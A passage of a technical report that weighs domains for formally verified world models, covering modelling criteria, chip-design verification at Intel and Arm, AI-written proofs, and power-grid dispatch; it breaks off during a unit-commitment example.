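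A water tank can easily be modelled well enough, because an error of 1 degree in the starting temperature is still about 1 degree an hour later. Many other systems can be modelled well enough if the controller can measure them often enough. A broom balanced on someone's palm is very sensitive to its starting position, but a person who watches it and keeps correcting can hold it up for minutes.

It is therefore easier to apply (c) to a question than to a whole field. The call lists weather and climate prediction among its possible fields. Predicting the temperature in a town an hour from now is feasible, but predicting whether it will rain there in a month is not. Averages can also be predictable where single cases aren't, so a bus company may know roughly how many people will travel on Monday without knowing whether any particular person will. For climate, epidemiology and economics, ARIA's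 2026 programme thesis suggests that verifiers might have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. That could be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so consistency alone can't support a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about chaos partly by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is weak support for any particular domain, because the AI might succeed by watching what happens and correcting its actions, and any model it had might be one that no human could read.

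Under criterion (e), a team needs data without systematic bias, a reason to think language models won't introduce bias from Internet text, or a plan for dealing with bias. Pressure readings from a water network meet this criterion because an engineer can check a suspect gauge against a good one.

Hospital triage is harder to model. Suppose two districts have the same number of seriously ill people, but in the poorer one only half of them ever see a doctor. The records will show half as much illness there. A planner could prove that ambulances go to each district in proportion to recorded need, and the poorer district would get a third of them when it should get half. More records of the same kind won't correct this. The hospital could survey people who never came in, and a plan to do so might satisfy (e), but the survey would add to the cost of the model.

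### Boundaries, sensors, drift and specifications

One of the call's implicit conditions is that the domain should have a clear boundary, meaning that everything relevant to the specification happens inside the model.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives two examples from software. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the Internet, she would need a model of every machine the program might reach, because the sequence of requests that causes the fault may look innocent.

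Both tasks involve the same program, and only the specification differs. A modeller can therefore often make a task tractable by weakening the specification or changing the system. Omohundro stresses that nobody has to verify systems in general, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. They can put up a fence or disconnect a network cable. In an existing plant, changes like these cost money, and that cost belongs in the payback calculation.

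The operator must also be able to observe the system's state. A tank with a working thermometer meets this condition, but an old water main may not, because its strength depends on corrosion that nobody can see without digging it up. A proof is still possible with incomplete measurements, since the verifier can check every state that fits them. But if the pipe could be anywhere between new and nearly rusted through, the highest pressure that can be proved safe may be too low to be useful.

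It matters that a domain changes slowly, because any change to the real system can make the model false. Railway track is a good case because it rarely moves unless someone has planned the work. Traffic is a bad case because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them. The cars would then have changed the traffic they drive in, so a million safe miles would be poor evidence that the next million will be safe.

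Drift reduces the benefit of proofs because the model and its proofs must be updated after each change to the plant. In the invented water company's accounts, proofs saved £0.8m a year by preventing accidents. If each update costs £10,000, 80 changes a year use up the whole saving. A company that replaces a few pumps each year would keep most of it, but one that rebuilds part of its works every week would spend about £0.5m a year on updates.

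Finally, experts should agree on the specification, and it should seldom change. Railway signalling meets this test, because engineers accept that two trains must not be on the same stretch of track. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers. They contrast this with requiring that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice, where people disagree about who has been harmed. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, noting that a real photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

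Even a narrow specification can hide disagreements. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while others would want 2 removed altogether, leaving 1, 3, 4. Only the person who made the request can say which is right.

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that a specification is correct either. In another of Lahiri's examples, reviewers approved a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty answer would pass even when the lists share elements. Researchers caught the mistake with an automatic test that alters correct answers and checks whether the specification rejects the altered ones.

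The rule for the water tank has the same gap. A controller that never switches the heater on will keep the water below 80°C. That satisfies the safety rule, but the owner wants hot water, so she needs a second requirement, such as reaching 60°C by six in the morning. A team can test both requirements before it builds anything by inventing a dozen good and bad days of tank operation and asking the people who run the tank which is which. If they can't agree, the domain isn't ready for a formal model.

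### Dickson's objections in a narrow domain

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that engineers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. His main example is the driverless car. Companies have invested heavily in these cars, lives depend on them, and engineers use formal verification on their on-board models, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

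Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that there is a wide range of guarantees between certainty and a mere estimate. A proof might show, for example, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating while in use. She also thinks short-term guarantees are worth having. In one design, the verifier only checks that the AI will leave the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can recover. Looking two steps ahead may be enough, and the verifier repeats the check as the system runs.

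These replies work only if the bounds are tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that such bounds are feasible "risible", and says he would love to see a demonstration project. Neither side can settle this for every field at once, but either could test it in a narrow domain. For the tank, anyone with a thermometer and a few hours could check whether 3 degrees a minute is a true bound.

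Ammann also concedes that the approach has substantial limits. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour. She excludes chatbots, and also problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averages are enough. Much of Dickson's case is about threats outside these limits, so that part of the case doesn't apply to a well-chosen first domain.

A small first domain avoids Dickson's objection about starting data. He notes that Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map one-millionth of a human brain, and he concludes that nobody will soon have the data to simulate people, but a tank owner needs only one reading. People can also write a small enough model themselves, which avoids his argument that AI will be able to help with modelling only when it is already too dangerous.

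Narrowing the question makes DNA synthesis easier to model, but it leaves out some harms. Dickson argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating whole human bodies. Ammann replies that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. She admits that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the larger defence system she would build on it is beyond current abilities. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson had already pointed out that a sequence could do harm if someone inserted it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

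Omohundro's version is narrower still. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would have to refuse everything else. Engineers could then try to prove, without modelling any biology, that the synthesiser obeys the list. Safety would still depend on the board's judgement about the biology, which becomes part of the trusted base.

Hatfield-Dodds would say that this only moves the problem, a complaint he makes about world models in general in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. That is a reasonable alternative, and a formal model for a first domain should be compared with it. If two engineers with a whiteboard find most of the same faults in a week, the formal model probably won't pay for itself.

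Another of Dickson's objections applies to every physical domain, however narrow. It is hard to confirm that the machine in use is the one described in the proof, and Dickson expects that doing so would require continuous and intrusive inspections. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. Those could show that nobody had swapped the software, but not that nobody had replaced the heating element.

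In a first domain, this mostly adds work, because the operator owns the plant, can open any cabinet, and already employs people to inspect the equipment. It is a much more serious problem when a regulator or a rival has to rely on the proof without that access. A narrow domain can also reduce the gap between a model and the world to a short list of things to measure, though it doesn't close the gap.

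Young makes a different, computational criticism in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is a good reason not to promise a verifier for everything, but it is less worrying for an engineer who can choose which system to verify and can therefore avoid the hard cases.

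### How to combine the criteria

In its 2024 call, ARIA expected a suitable field to meet all seven of its criteria. It judged the proposals on a separate set of criteria, where it expected proposals to "spike", with different strengths and weaknesses. Someone comparing domains has to decide whether to require a domain to meet every criterion or to accept weaknesses on some if it is strong on others.

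A domain that fails an essential technical condition should be ruled out, because high scores on the other conditions can't make up for the failure. Adding up scores is the easiest method, but it can rank such a domain first. Suppose an assessor scores two domains from 0 to 5 on each of the eight technical conditions. One gets 0 on known science and 5 on everything else, for a total of 35. The other gets 4 on everything, for a total of 32. The first domain ranks higher, although nobody knows how to write its model.

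However, there are good arguments against making every condition pass-or-fail. If assessors wrongly fail a good domain on each condition 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the domain has only a 43% chance of passing all eight. A strict cut-off also treats a domain that narrowly misses a condition the same as one that misses it badly. And some failures can be repaired, for instance by installing sensors or surveying the patients who are missing from the records.

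A sensible compromise is to ask whether the people paying for the model could fix the weakness. If they could, the payback calculation should include the cost of the repair. This usually applies to poor sensors, biased data and fast drift. A domain with many such problems will be too expensive to model.

Unsolved science is different, because a water company can't buy a theory that doesn't exist. The same is true of outcomes that are unpredictable over the period that matters, specifications that experts can't agree on, and boundaries that nobody can draw. These four should be pass-or-fail tests, as should one commercial condition, that somebody would use the model before any verifier-gated AI exists. The ladder of problems, (a), is better treated as a preference. It matters a great deal to a funder who wants general tools, but a small model can pay for itself even if nobody builds a larger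 one.

Assessors should apply these tests to the narrowest question that a buyer would pay to have answered, because a field may fail the tests even when one task within it passes. They should also be allowed to answer "don't know". In that case, a few weeks of measurements or interviews will often provide an answer for much less than a model would cost.

Even with this rule, some criteria conflict. The commercial criterion (d) favours fields where people don't trust automation because mistakes would be dangerous. In many of those fields, the automation works among people, which makes the boundary hard to draw. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates exploit this conflict. He says they have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because AI in general needs rigorous guarantees.

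A factory robot shows the conflict between how easy a setting is to model and how much a safety proof would add. The robot's surroundings are easy to model inside a locked cage, but the cage already protects people, so a proof adds little. A proof would be very valuable for a robot on a busy street, but nobody could write the model. The promising case is in between, where people sometimes walk past a robot arm that has no cage.

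Suppose the arm must be still before anyone can touch it. It moves at up to 1 metre a second and takes half a second to detect someone and stop. If people approach at no more than 2 metres a second, the gap can shrink by 1.5 metres in that half second, so the arm has to begin stopping when someone is 1.5 metres away. If people might run at 6 metres a second, that distance grows to 3.5 metres. If there is a walkway 2 metres from the arm, the arm can keep working as people pass under the 2-metre-a-second assumption, but it has to stop for every passer-by if they might run, and a cage may be cheaper. If a turnstile or a strict rule can stop people from running, the factory can safely assume the lower speed.

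## Chip design: what made formal verification worth buying

Chipmakers decide in advance how every part of a processor may behave, then have it built to match. This gives them far more control over their product than a factory has over the people walking past a robot arm. Some chipmakers have been paying for formal models and proofs since the 1990s, long before anyone proposed verifier-gated AI, so their experience shows what made the purchase worthwhile.

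### What the engineers model

A processor works in steps set by a clock. It keeps its current values in small stores called registers, and between ticks its circuits compute the registers' next values. Engineers describe this behavior at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language that looks much like a programming language. Software turns the RTL into logic gates, and after more layout work the design goes to a factory.

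The RTL is already a formal world model, because it specifies exactly what each register will hold after the next clock tick. A chipmaker has to write the RTL anyway to make the chip, which removes much of the build cost from the payback formula. A water company, by contrast, has to pay someone to model pipes it already owns.

The specification is separate. For a complete processor, it is the instruction set, which lists the commands programs can use and what each must do. For an adder, it can be a single equation. Arithmetic on fractions follows a published standard, IEEE 754, which specifies how a processor should round each result.

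### Why testing isn't enough

An instruction that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

Before the chip exists, engineers can't run anywhere near a billion tests a second. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a simulation of the complete chip ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the chip itself. A large group of servers ran simulations before manufacture, but all of them together covered no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

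Most inputs exercise the same circuits in the same way, so good testers pick awkward cases and add random ones instead of trying every input. This finds most mistakes, but it can miss one that depends on a rare combination of digits.

### The Pentium division bug

To make division faster in the Pentium, released in 1993, Intel's designers had the chip work in base 4 and look up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. As *Intel's $475 million error* explains, five entries held a 0 instead of a 2. When a division used one of them, it got a digit so wrong that later steps couldn't correct it, and the answer came out slightly off.

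Only about one in 9 billion values triggered the error. Someone would have had to try about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Intel's testers found it in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. That October, a mathematics professor named Nicely, who was studying the reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that three different Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441.

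At first, Intel would replace a chip only if the customer could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. The story reached CNN and the talk shows. In December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement and took a charge of $475m. Some of that loss came from the way Intel treated its customers, so an ordinary arithmetic bug would probably cost less.

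The cause is still in dispute. Intel said a faulty script had dropped five entries from the table. *Intel's $475 million error* reports a later examination of the transistors under a microscope, which suggests that a mathematical mistake in defining the table left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless. The cause determines which check would have caught the bug. If a script dropped the entries, comparing the chip with the intended table would have been enough. If the intended table was itself wrong, the chip would have passed that comparison, and only a proof that the method divides correctly would have exposed the fault.

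The proof methods already existed at the time of the recall. Intel and an industry body had been funding academic research on them since 1990, according to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a talk by one of Intel's principal engineers. Intel set up its own formal verification research group in early 1995. By 1998, the group had verified the whole floating-point unit of the next processor, the Pentium Pro, and from 1999 Intel used the methods in production. A 2003 analysis estimated that a similar bug would by then have cost $12bn, because Intel was selling so many more chips.

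### How the methods work

Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of the same circuit. Suppose an engineer replaces "(A and B) or (A and C)" with "A and (B or C)" to save a gate. The tool feeds the same inputs to both versions and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. A program then searches for an input that produces a 1, and can prove that no such input exists if that is the case. The method can't find a mistake that both versions share. O'Leary describes it as widely used in the industry. Intel uses it to check, among other things, that the detailed circuit drawings match the RTL.

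Property checking starts from an assertion, which is a statement about how a circuit should behave over time. The tool looks for a sequence of events, starting from reset, that breaks the assertion. It may find one, prove that none exists, or establish only that none occurs within some number of clock cycles. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman et al., 2017) gives an example from Intel's graphics chips, in which three units competed for two output ports. If all three kept asking while the ports became free alternately, the circuit served two of them and ignored the third forever. Another bug appeared only if a particular sequence of four inputs followed after a counter had passed two billion.

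Symbolic trajectory evaluation is a kind of simulation that uses names in place of 0s and 1s. To check a circuit that adds two single bits, the engineer puts p on one wire and q on the other. The circuit should produce the sum "p or q, but not both" and the carry "p and q". One run covers all four cases. For two 64-bit numbers, a run with 128 names covers all 2¹²⁸ cases, as long as the formulas fit in the computer's memory.

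Engineers keep the formulas small by marking some wires as "unknown". A result that holds with a wire unknown must hold whether the wire carries 0 or 1, so the proof is still valid. This is the same tradeoff as assuming a higher heating rate for the water tank. If engineers mark too many wires as unknown, the output is also unknown and they can't prove anything.

Multiplication produces formulas that are too big to handle whole, so engineers split the circuit into parts and use theorem proving to combine the results. A multiplier does roughly what people do on paper. To find 23 × 47, it works out 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, and adds them to get 1,081. Symbolic trajectory evaluation can check that the circuit computes each partial product correctly and adds them correctly. A theorem prover then uses the ordinary laws of arithmetic to check that these steps together always give the product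 of the two numbers. A person usually has to guide the proof, but the prover checks every step.

In *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001) show how much of the work comes before any proof. Documentation is often incomplete or out of date, so to verify an adder for fractions, they began by adding 1.0 and 0.0 until they understood which control signals the circuit needed. They then wrote a reference model of correct addition and compared it with the circuit on chosen numbers. Most disagreements at this stage come from mistakes in the engineers' own model. Next, they split the symbolic check into several hundred cases. Finally, they proved that the reference model agreed with a formal version of the IEEE standard, in case they had copied a fault from the circuit into the model.

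### What happened when Intel replaced tests with proofs

Intel had formally verified the arithmetic in most of its processors for about ten years before the Core i7, usually in addition to full testing. For the Core i7, Kaivola and his colleagues relied mainly on proofs to check the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the computing. The cluster handles more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps that make up each instruction. The team kept some simulation for early checks and moderate stress testing. They dropped the largest part of the usual testing, in which engineers list situations they want to test and run random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred.

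Between five and eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about 20 person-years. The team was about the size of a normal testing team, or perhaps slightly larger. A new processor typically takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proofs were at most 2% of the effort.

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster. One arose because the specification left open a condition it should have covered. Another was in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying when the design went to the factory. The third occurred because the execution cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong. Simulation of the full chip had already caught two other bugs that the proofs missed. Of the five, three came from wrong specifications and two from proofs that weren't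 ready in time.

This is good evidence that proofs can replace most testing of such a component without making it worse, but weaker evidence that proofs are better than testing. The people who did the work also wrote the paper, nobody tested a matching cluster the old way, and the bug counts weren't adjusted for each cluster's size or difficulty. The team could also reuse code and experience from earlier processors, which a first-time buyer wouldn't have.

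Kaivola and colleagues explain why formal verification had often looked like poor value at Intel. If engineers test a design thoroughly before trying to prove it correct, the tests have already found most of the bugs, and finding the few that remain takes a lot of proof work. Proving only part of a design doesn't reduce testing either. Testers rely on planned scenarios to also expose problems nobody anticipated, so they still have to test the parts that have been proved correct. Proofs save the most work when they replace the tests for a whole component.

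At an assumed $300,000 a person-year, the Core i7 proofs cost $6m. If added to full testing, they would have paid for themselves by lowering the chance of a Pentium-sized loss by about 1.3 percentage points, or the chance of a $12bn loss by 0.05 points. As a replacement for a testing team of similar size, they cost very little extra, so even a tiny reduction in that risk would have justified them.

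Maintaining the proofs could still have made verification too expensive, because engineers keep changing the RTL until a few weeks before the design goes to the factory. Intel's verifiers reran some proofs every night and the full set every week. They also kept the names and timing of each chip's signals in a separate layer, so a new design didn't require a new specification. Many of Intel's arithmetic proofs descend from the ones for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary considers the cost of re-verifying more important than the cost of the first verification.

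A formal model can have uses other than proof. *Microcode Verification* describes a formal processor model, written for a theorem prover, that also runs as a simulator at about 250,000 microinstructions a second, so its owners can try out code on it without proving anything.

### Later figures from Intel and Arm

Arithmetic is an easy case for these methods, but Intel later used property checking on other kinds of logic too. In a graphics project, it trained 85 engineers, most of whom were new to formal methods. They found 82 bugs in 12 weeks, although the paper on the project also gives slightly higher totals. The team started after testing had passed a major milestone, so these were bugs that months of simulation had missed.

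KiranKumar and colleagues claim a "weighted" return 220 times that of simulation. The weights depend on how long the team expected simulation to take to find the same bugs, so the figure doesn't mean that Intel got back $220 for every dollar. For the rarest bugs, simulation could have taken years. Nobody would have run it for that long, so the 82 bugs are better evidence than the multiple.

*Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign-off* (Chen, Vallabhapurapu and colleagues) describes a new design of more than 20 million gates in Intel's Optane memory group. Seven people, only two of them experienced in formal methods, checked most of its blocks as the designers wrote them. By the first major milestone, the project had found more than 200 bugs. A comparable earlier project, which used only simulation, had found 21 by the same milestone and took several more months to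 reach the same total.

The comparison involves only two designs, both chosen by the group, and the new one may have had more bugs. But if both had about the same number, the proofs mainly revealed bugs earlier, which saves money. O'Leary uses a chart on which the cost of a bug rises from about a thousand dollars towards a billion as engineers find it later. The Optane team also proved that its design could never deadlock, meaning that no set of blocks could wait for each other forever. To do so, the team replaced each block with a much simpler model, then checked the RTL against the assumptions in those models.

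At Arm, whose processor designs are in most mobile phones, formal methods took less than 10% of the verification budget for the Cortex-A12 processor and found 18% of the bugs, or possibly 25%. These figures come from an Arm engineer's talk at a user meeting of Jasper, which sold formal tools, as reported in *Using Formal to Find Bugs in ARM Microprocessors* (McLellan, 2013). The engineer put the return at 2.5 times that of simulation. That multiple seems to be 25% divided by 10%, which compares formal methods with the whole budget rather than with simulation alone. Formal methods found about twice as many bugs per pound as everything else if they found 18% of the bugs, and about three times as many if they found 25%.

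Arm's figures are averages. A team that first uses formal methods where they work best should expect to find fewer bugs per pound if it doubles the budget. So the figures support spending something on proofs but don't show how much.

### What the industry surveys show

The broadest figures come from the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey that Wilson Research Group ran for Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. It covers 604 people, 320 of whom work on chips with fixed circuits. Verification takes up about half of project time, so chipmakers already spend heavily on work that proofs could partly replace.

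In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the fixed-circuit group reported that the first manufactured version of their chip was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. If all 320 answered the question, that is 16 people. The rate had stayed between 30% and 33% for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, which comes from Siemens's training site. However, Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against direct comparisons with surveys before 2024, because the company changed how it recruited people that year. (Its own accounts of 2024 conflict. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the old method of recruiting from industry lists.)

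Formal methods became more common over the same period. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* reports that more than a third of fixed-circuit projects in the 2022 survey used property checking, as did about half of the fixed-circuit projects with over 10 million gates. Siemens' *Part 9* (2022) reports that property checking had grown 4.2% a year since 2012. Murphy's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (2024) reports that about half of reported use is through ready-made checks, which don't require engineers to write their own properties.

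This doesn't show that formal methods don't work, because difficult chips are more likely to need another version and their makers are also more likely to pay for proofs. Siemens doesn't claim to know the cause of the decline, but points to more processors, more software and stricter safety and security requirements. Measuring the benefit of formal verification would require comparing similar projects with and without it, which these surveys don't do.

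The surveys give reason to doubt the largest claims. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, the head of Axiomise, a company that sells formal verification services, argues that chipmakers could avoid all new versions caused by logic errors if they used formal methods early and correctly. But Intel's Core i7 team had years of experience and more freedom than most to replace testing with formal verification, and three logic bugs still reached its first chips.

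### AI that writes properties and proofs

Formal verification needs people who can write good properties and get difficult proofs to finish. Murphy thinks this takes a puzzle-solver's mindset and constant practice, which is why many companies hire specialists. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a test of how well language models turn written specifications into assertions, calls this task a major bottleneck. If AI could do the work, more companies could afford proofs.

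By 2026, researchers were using AI for several parts of this work. *Rtl2lean* (2026) presents a tool that translates RTL into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A language model proposes intermediate results, and Lean's small core program accepts only those with valid proofs. *CircuitProver* (2026) uses AI agents that write circuit proofs in Lean and can reuse proofs from a library. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) combines a language model with a property checker to repair multi-line faults in a processor's code. Earlier repair work had concentrated on single-line faults, and one such system could fix up to 60% of reported bugs.

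This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for, where an untrusted AI writes proofs and a simple checker verifies them. But no program can reject a wrong specification the way Lean rejects an invalid proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) warns that assertions and proofs can pass every available check without capturing what the designers wanted.

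Intel's graphics bug shows how this could happen. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to write assertions for the faulty circuit from the RTL alone, as some of these tools do. It might write that the neglected unit gets a port "unless both of the others are waiting". The circuit satisfies this assertion, so the proof succeeds and the bug becomes part of the specification. An AI working from a written requirement that every unit must eventually get a port would have found the bug. AssertLLM2 also finds that the measures used in earlier tests were so poor that they can make AI-written assertions look more useful than they are.

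Of the five bugs that the Core i7 proofs missed, two were in unfinished work, and using AI to write proofs faster might have caught them. The other three came from wrong specifications, which faster proof-writing would not have fixed. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing their specifications with the testers' reference model would probably have caught at least two of those three. AI could also reduce the work of that comparison, but the comparison could miss errors if the same AI had written both the specifications and the reference model from the same mistaken source.

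In Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so it doesn't show how many companies let language models write properties or proofs.

### How chip design scores

Whether chip design is a good first domain depends on how much of the chip the buyer wants to verify. An arithmetic unit does very well on the tests for a first domain, while a complete chip with its software does much worse.

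| Test | Arithmetic unit | Complete chip with its software |
|---|---|---|
| Known science | Pass | Pass for the logic; some electrical effects are hard to predict |
| Predictable over the period that matters | Pass | Pass within one clock; less so where two clocks meet |
| Clear boundary | Pass, with documented connections to other units | Doubtful, because software, power and workload all matter |
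| Agreed specification | Pass | Often fails, because much of it is English text and diagrams |
| Useful before verifier-gated AI | Pass, in production since 1999 | Pass for individual blocks and features |
| Simple and complex versions | From a one-bit adder to a full unit | From one block to a network of them |
| Drift | Stops when the factory makes the chip | Continues as the software changes |
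| Baseline | Testing with known costs | Testing with known costs |

Chip design is weakest on ARIA's criterion (d), that people in the field hold back from using AI because they don't trust it. Mistakes in chips are expensive, but most verification teams already use AI for something, and they can test its output before the chip is manufactured.

The larger problem for a new investor is that Intel and Arm already use formal tools for part of their verification, and these do much of what a newcomer would offer. A newcomer may find more room among companies that build processors with RISC-V, an open instruction set. Murphy reports that Arm spends $100m to $150m a year on verification and has decades of test material, resources that a small RISC-V company lacks. He also reports that Axiomise's tool found more than 70 deadlocks in one RISC-V processor that others had already verified. That figure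 comes from the tool's seller, but it suggests that such companies have bugs worth paying to find.

### A product made to match its model

RTL describes a chip accurately because engineers and factories make the chip match it. The voltage on a wire can take any value in a range, but designers build each gate to treat low voltages as 0 and high ones as 1, and to output a clean low or high voltage, so small disturbances die out. Designers also leave enough time between clock ticks for signals to settle. The factory tests the finished chips and discards any that don't behave as designed.

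Kaivola and colleagues note that engineers can't always model electrical behaviour accurately in advance, so a real circuit may behave differently from its logical description. After the first chips arrive, Intel typically spends 9 to 12 months on further testing and corrections. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that even when every formal property passes, a product can still fail when its hardware, software and power management interact under real conditions.

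Engineers can sometimes account for a physical effect by letting the model allow more than one outcome. When a signal crosses between parts of a chip that run on different clocks, it may change just as a register reads it, and the register may then settle on either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues used a tool that allows for both results at every such crossing, and they found bugs that their other checks had missed.

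When a chip doesn't fit the model, engineers can change the chip. This control over the product is the best reason to choose chip design, and also the main objection to it. A hydrologist whose model of an aquifer is wrong has to change the model, and may not know how. Success with chips is therefore good evidence that people can prove useful things about very complicated systems they have designed, but much weaker evidence that they can find a true and useful bound for a system nobody designed.

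Even in chip design, people struggle to model whatever lies outside the part they are verifying. A proof about one block needs assumptions about the signals from neighbouring blocks, and O'Leary says the effort of writing them limits how widely engineers use formal methods. The Core i7 team turned its assumptions into automatic checks that ran during full-chip simulation, and had to correct many of them. Those neighbouring blocks were parts of the same processor, designed by colleagues in the same company, whereas someone modelling a reservoir would have to make assumptions about rainfall.

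## Power-grid control: what existing models earn and what proofs would add

As with a chip, engineers designed a power grid's components and know how each line, transformer and generator behaves. But as with a reservoir, they don't control the weather or demand. Grid operators have used mathematical models for decades and have published some of the savings. The case for power grids as a first domain therefore depends on what proofs would add to models that already save a great deal of money.

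### The models operators already use

Nobody can tell electricity which line to take. Power enters the grid at some junctions, leaves at others, and divides among the routes between them according to the electrical properties of the lines. Engineers call the junctions buses, and they use a power flow calculation to find out how much each line will carry. If a line loses very little energy as heat, the power through it is

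P = (V₁V₂ ÷ X) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, and X is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Voltage on the grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and θ₁ − θ₂ is how far the first end is ahead of the second in that cycle. The power arriving at each bus must also equal the power leaving it. A computer solves all these equations together.

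A full calculation includes reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle without delivering any energy overall. Operators care about it because it pushes voltages up or down. For quick studies, they often leave it out, assume every voltage is normal, and treat the flow as proportional to the angle difference. This makes the equations linear and much faster to solve, but the simplified model can't show that a voltage is too high.

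Operators use optimal dispatch to choose how much each running power station should produce to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading a line. They choose which stations to switch on earlier, often the day before, in a step called unit commitment. This is a harder problem because a station is either on or off, and starting one takes time and money.

These plans must also satisfy a security rule called N−1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 such cases but about 50 million pairs, so operators don't usually check every pair. After a real loss, they rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

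### Three lines in a triangle

Suppose three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle, and each line can carry up to 70 MW. Bus 1 connects to a large region with plenty of cheap power, and a town at bus 3 needs 90 MW. Power reaches the town both directly and through bus 2. The angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is the same along both routes, but the route through bus 2 splits it across two lines, so each of those lines carries half as much as the direct line. In the simplified model, the direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the other two carry 30 MW each, all within the limit.

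But if the direct line fails, all 90 MW goes through bus 2 and overloads both of the remaining lines. To satisfy N−1, the operator can bring in only 70 MW and run a small power station in the town for the other 20:

| What fails | 90 MW from bus 1 | 70 MW from bus 1, 20 MW generated in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 MW direct, 30 MW through bus 2 | 46.7 MW direct, 23.3 MW through bus 2 |
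| The direct line | 90 MW through bus 2: overload | 70 MW through bus 2 |
| Either of the other lines | 90 MW direct: overload | 70 MW direct |
| The town's power station | Not in use | 60 MW direct, 30 MW through bus 2 |

The second plan survives every loss in the table, as long as the region can supply another 20 MW when the town's station fails. If power costs £50 a megawatt-hour from the region and £90 from the town's station, this security makes the second plan £800 an hour more expensive than the first, or about £7m a year.

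A line's limit depends on the weather, because current heats the metal, which expands and lets the line sag towards whatever is below. Suppose that on a hot, still afternoon the lines can carry only 65 MW. The proof that the second plan is secure remains valid for the model, where the limit is 70 MW. While all three lines work, none carries more than 47 MW, so the error goes unnoticed. Then the direct line fails, 70 MW flows through the other two, and one of them overheats and sags into a tree.

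The operator could protect the town by assuming a limit of 60 MW all year. That means generating another 10 MW locally, which costs an extra £3.5m a year. Temperature sensors on three lines would probably be much cheaper, and would let the operator use the full 70 MW in winter.

### What optimisation has earned

US grid operators saved a lot of money by changing how they solved unit commitment, the problem of choosing which generators to run and when. According to FERC (2011), the federal energy regulator, the operators' earlier software used approximations that generally missed the cheapest schedule. Mixed-integer programming could represent the on-or-off choices exactly, but the industry had abandoned it because it couldn't find a good answer in time.

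A small example shows how the method works. A town needs 100 MW for one hour and has three power stations:

| Station | Cost of switching on | Cost per MWh | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,500 | £20 | 80 MW |
| B | £400 | £30 | 60 MW |
| C | £100 | £50 | 50 MW |

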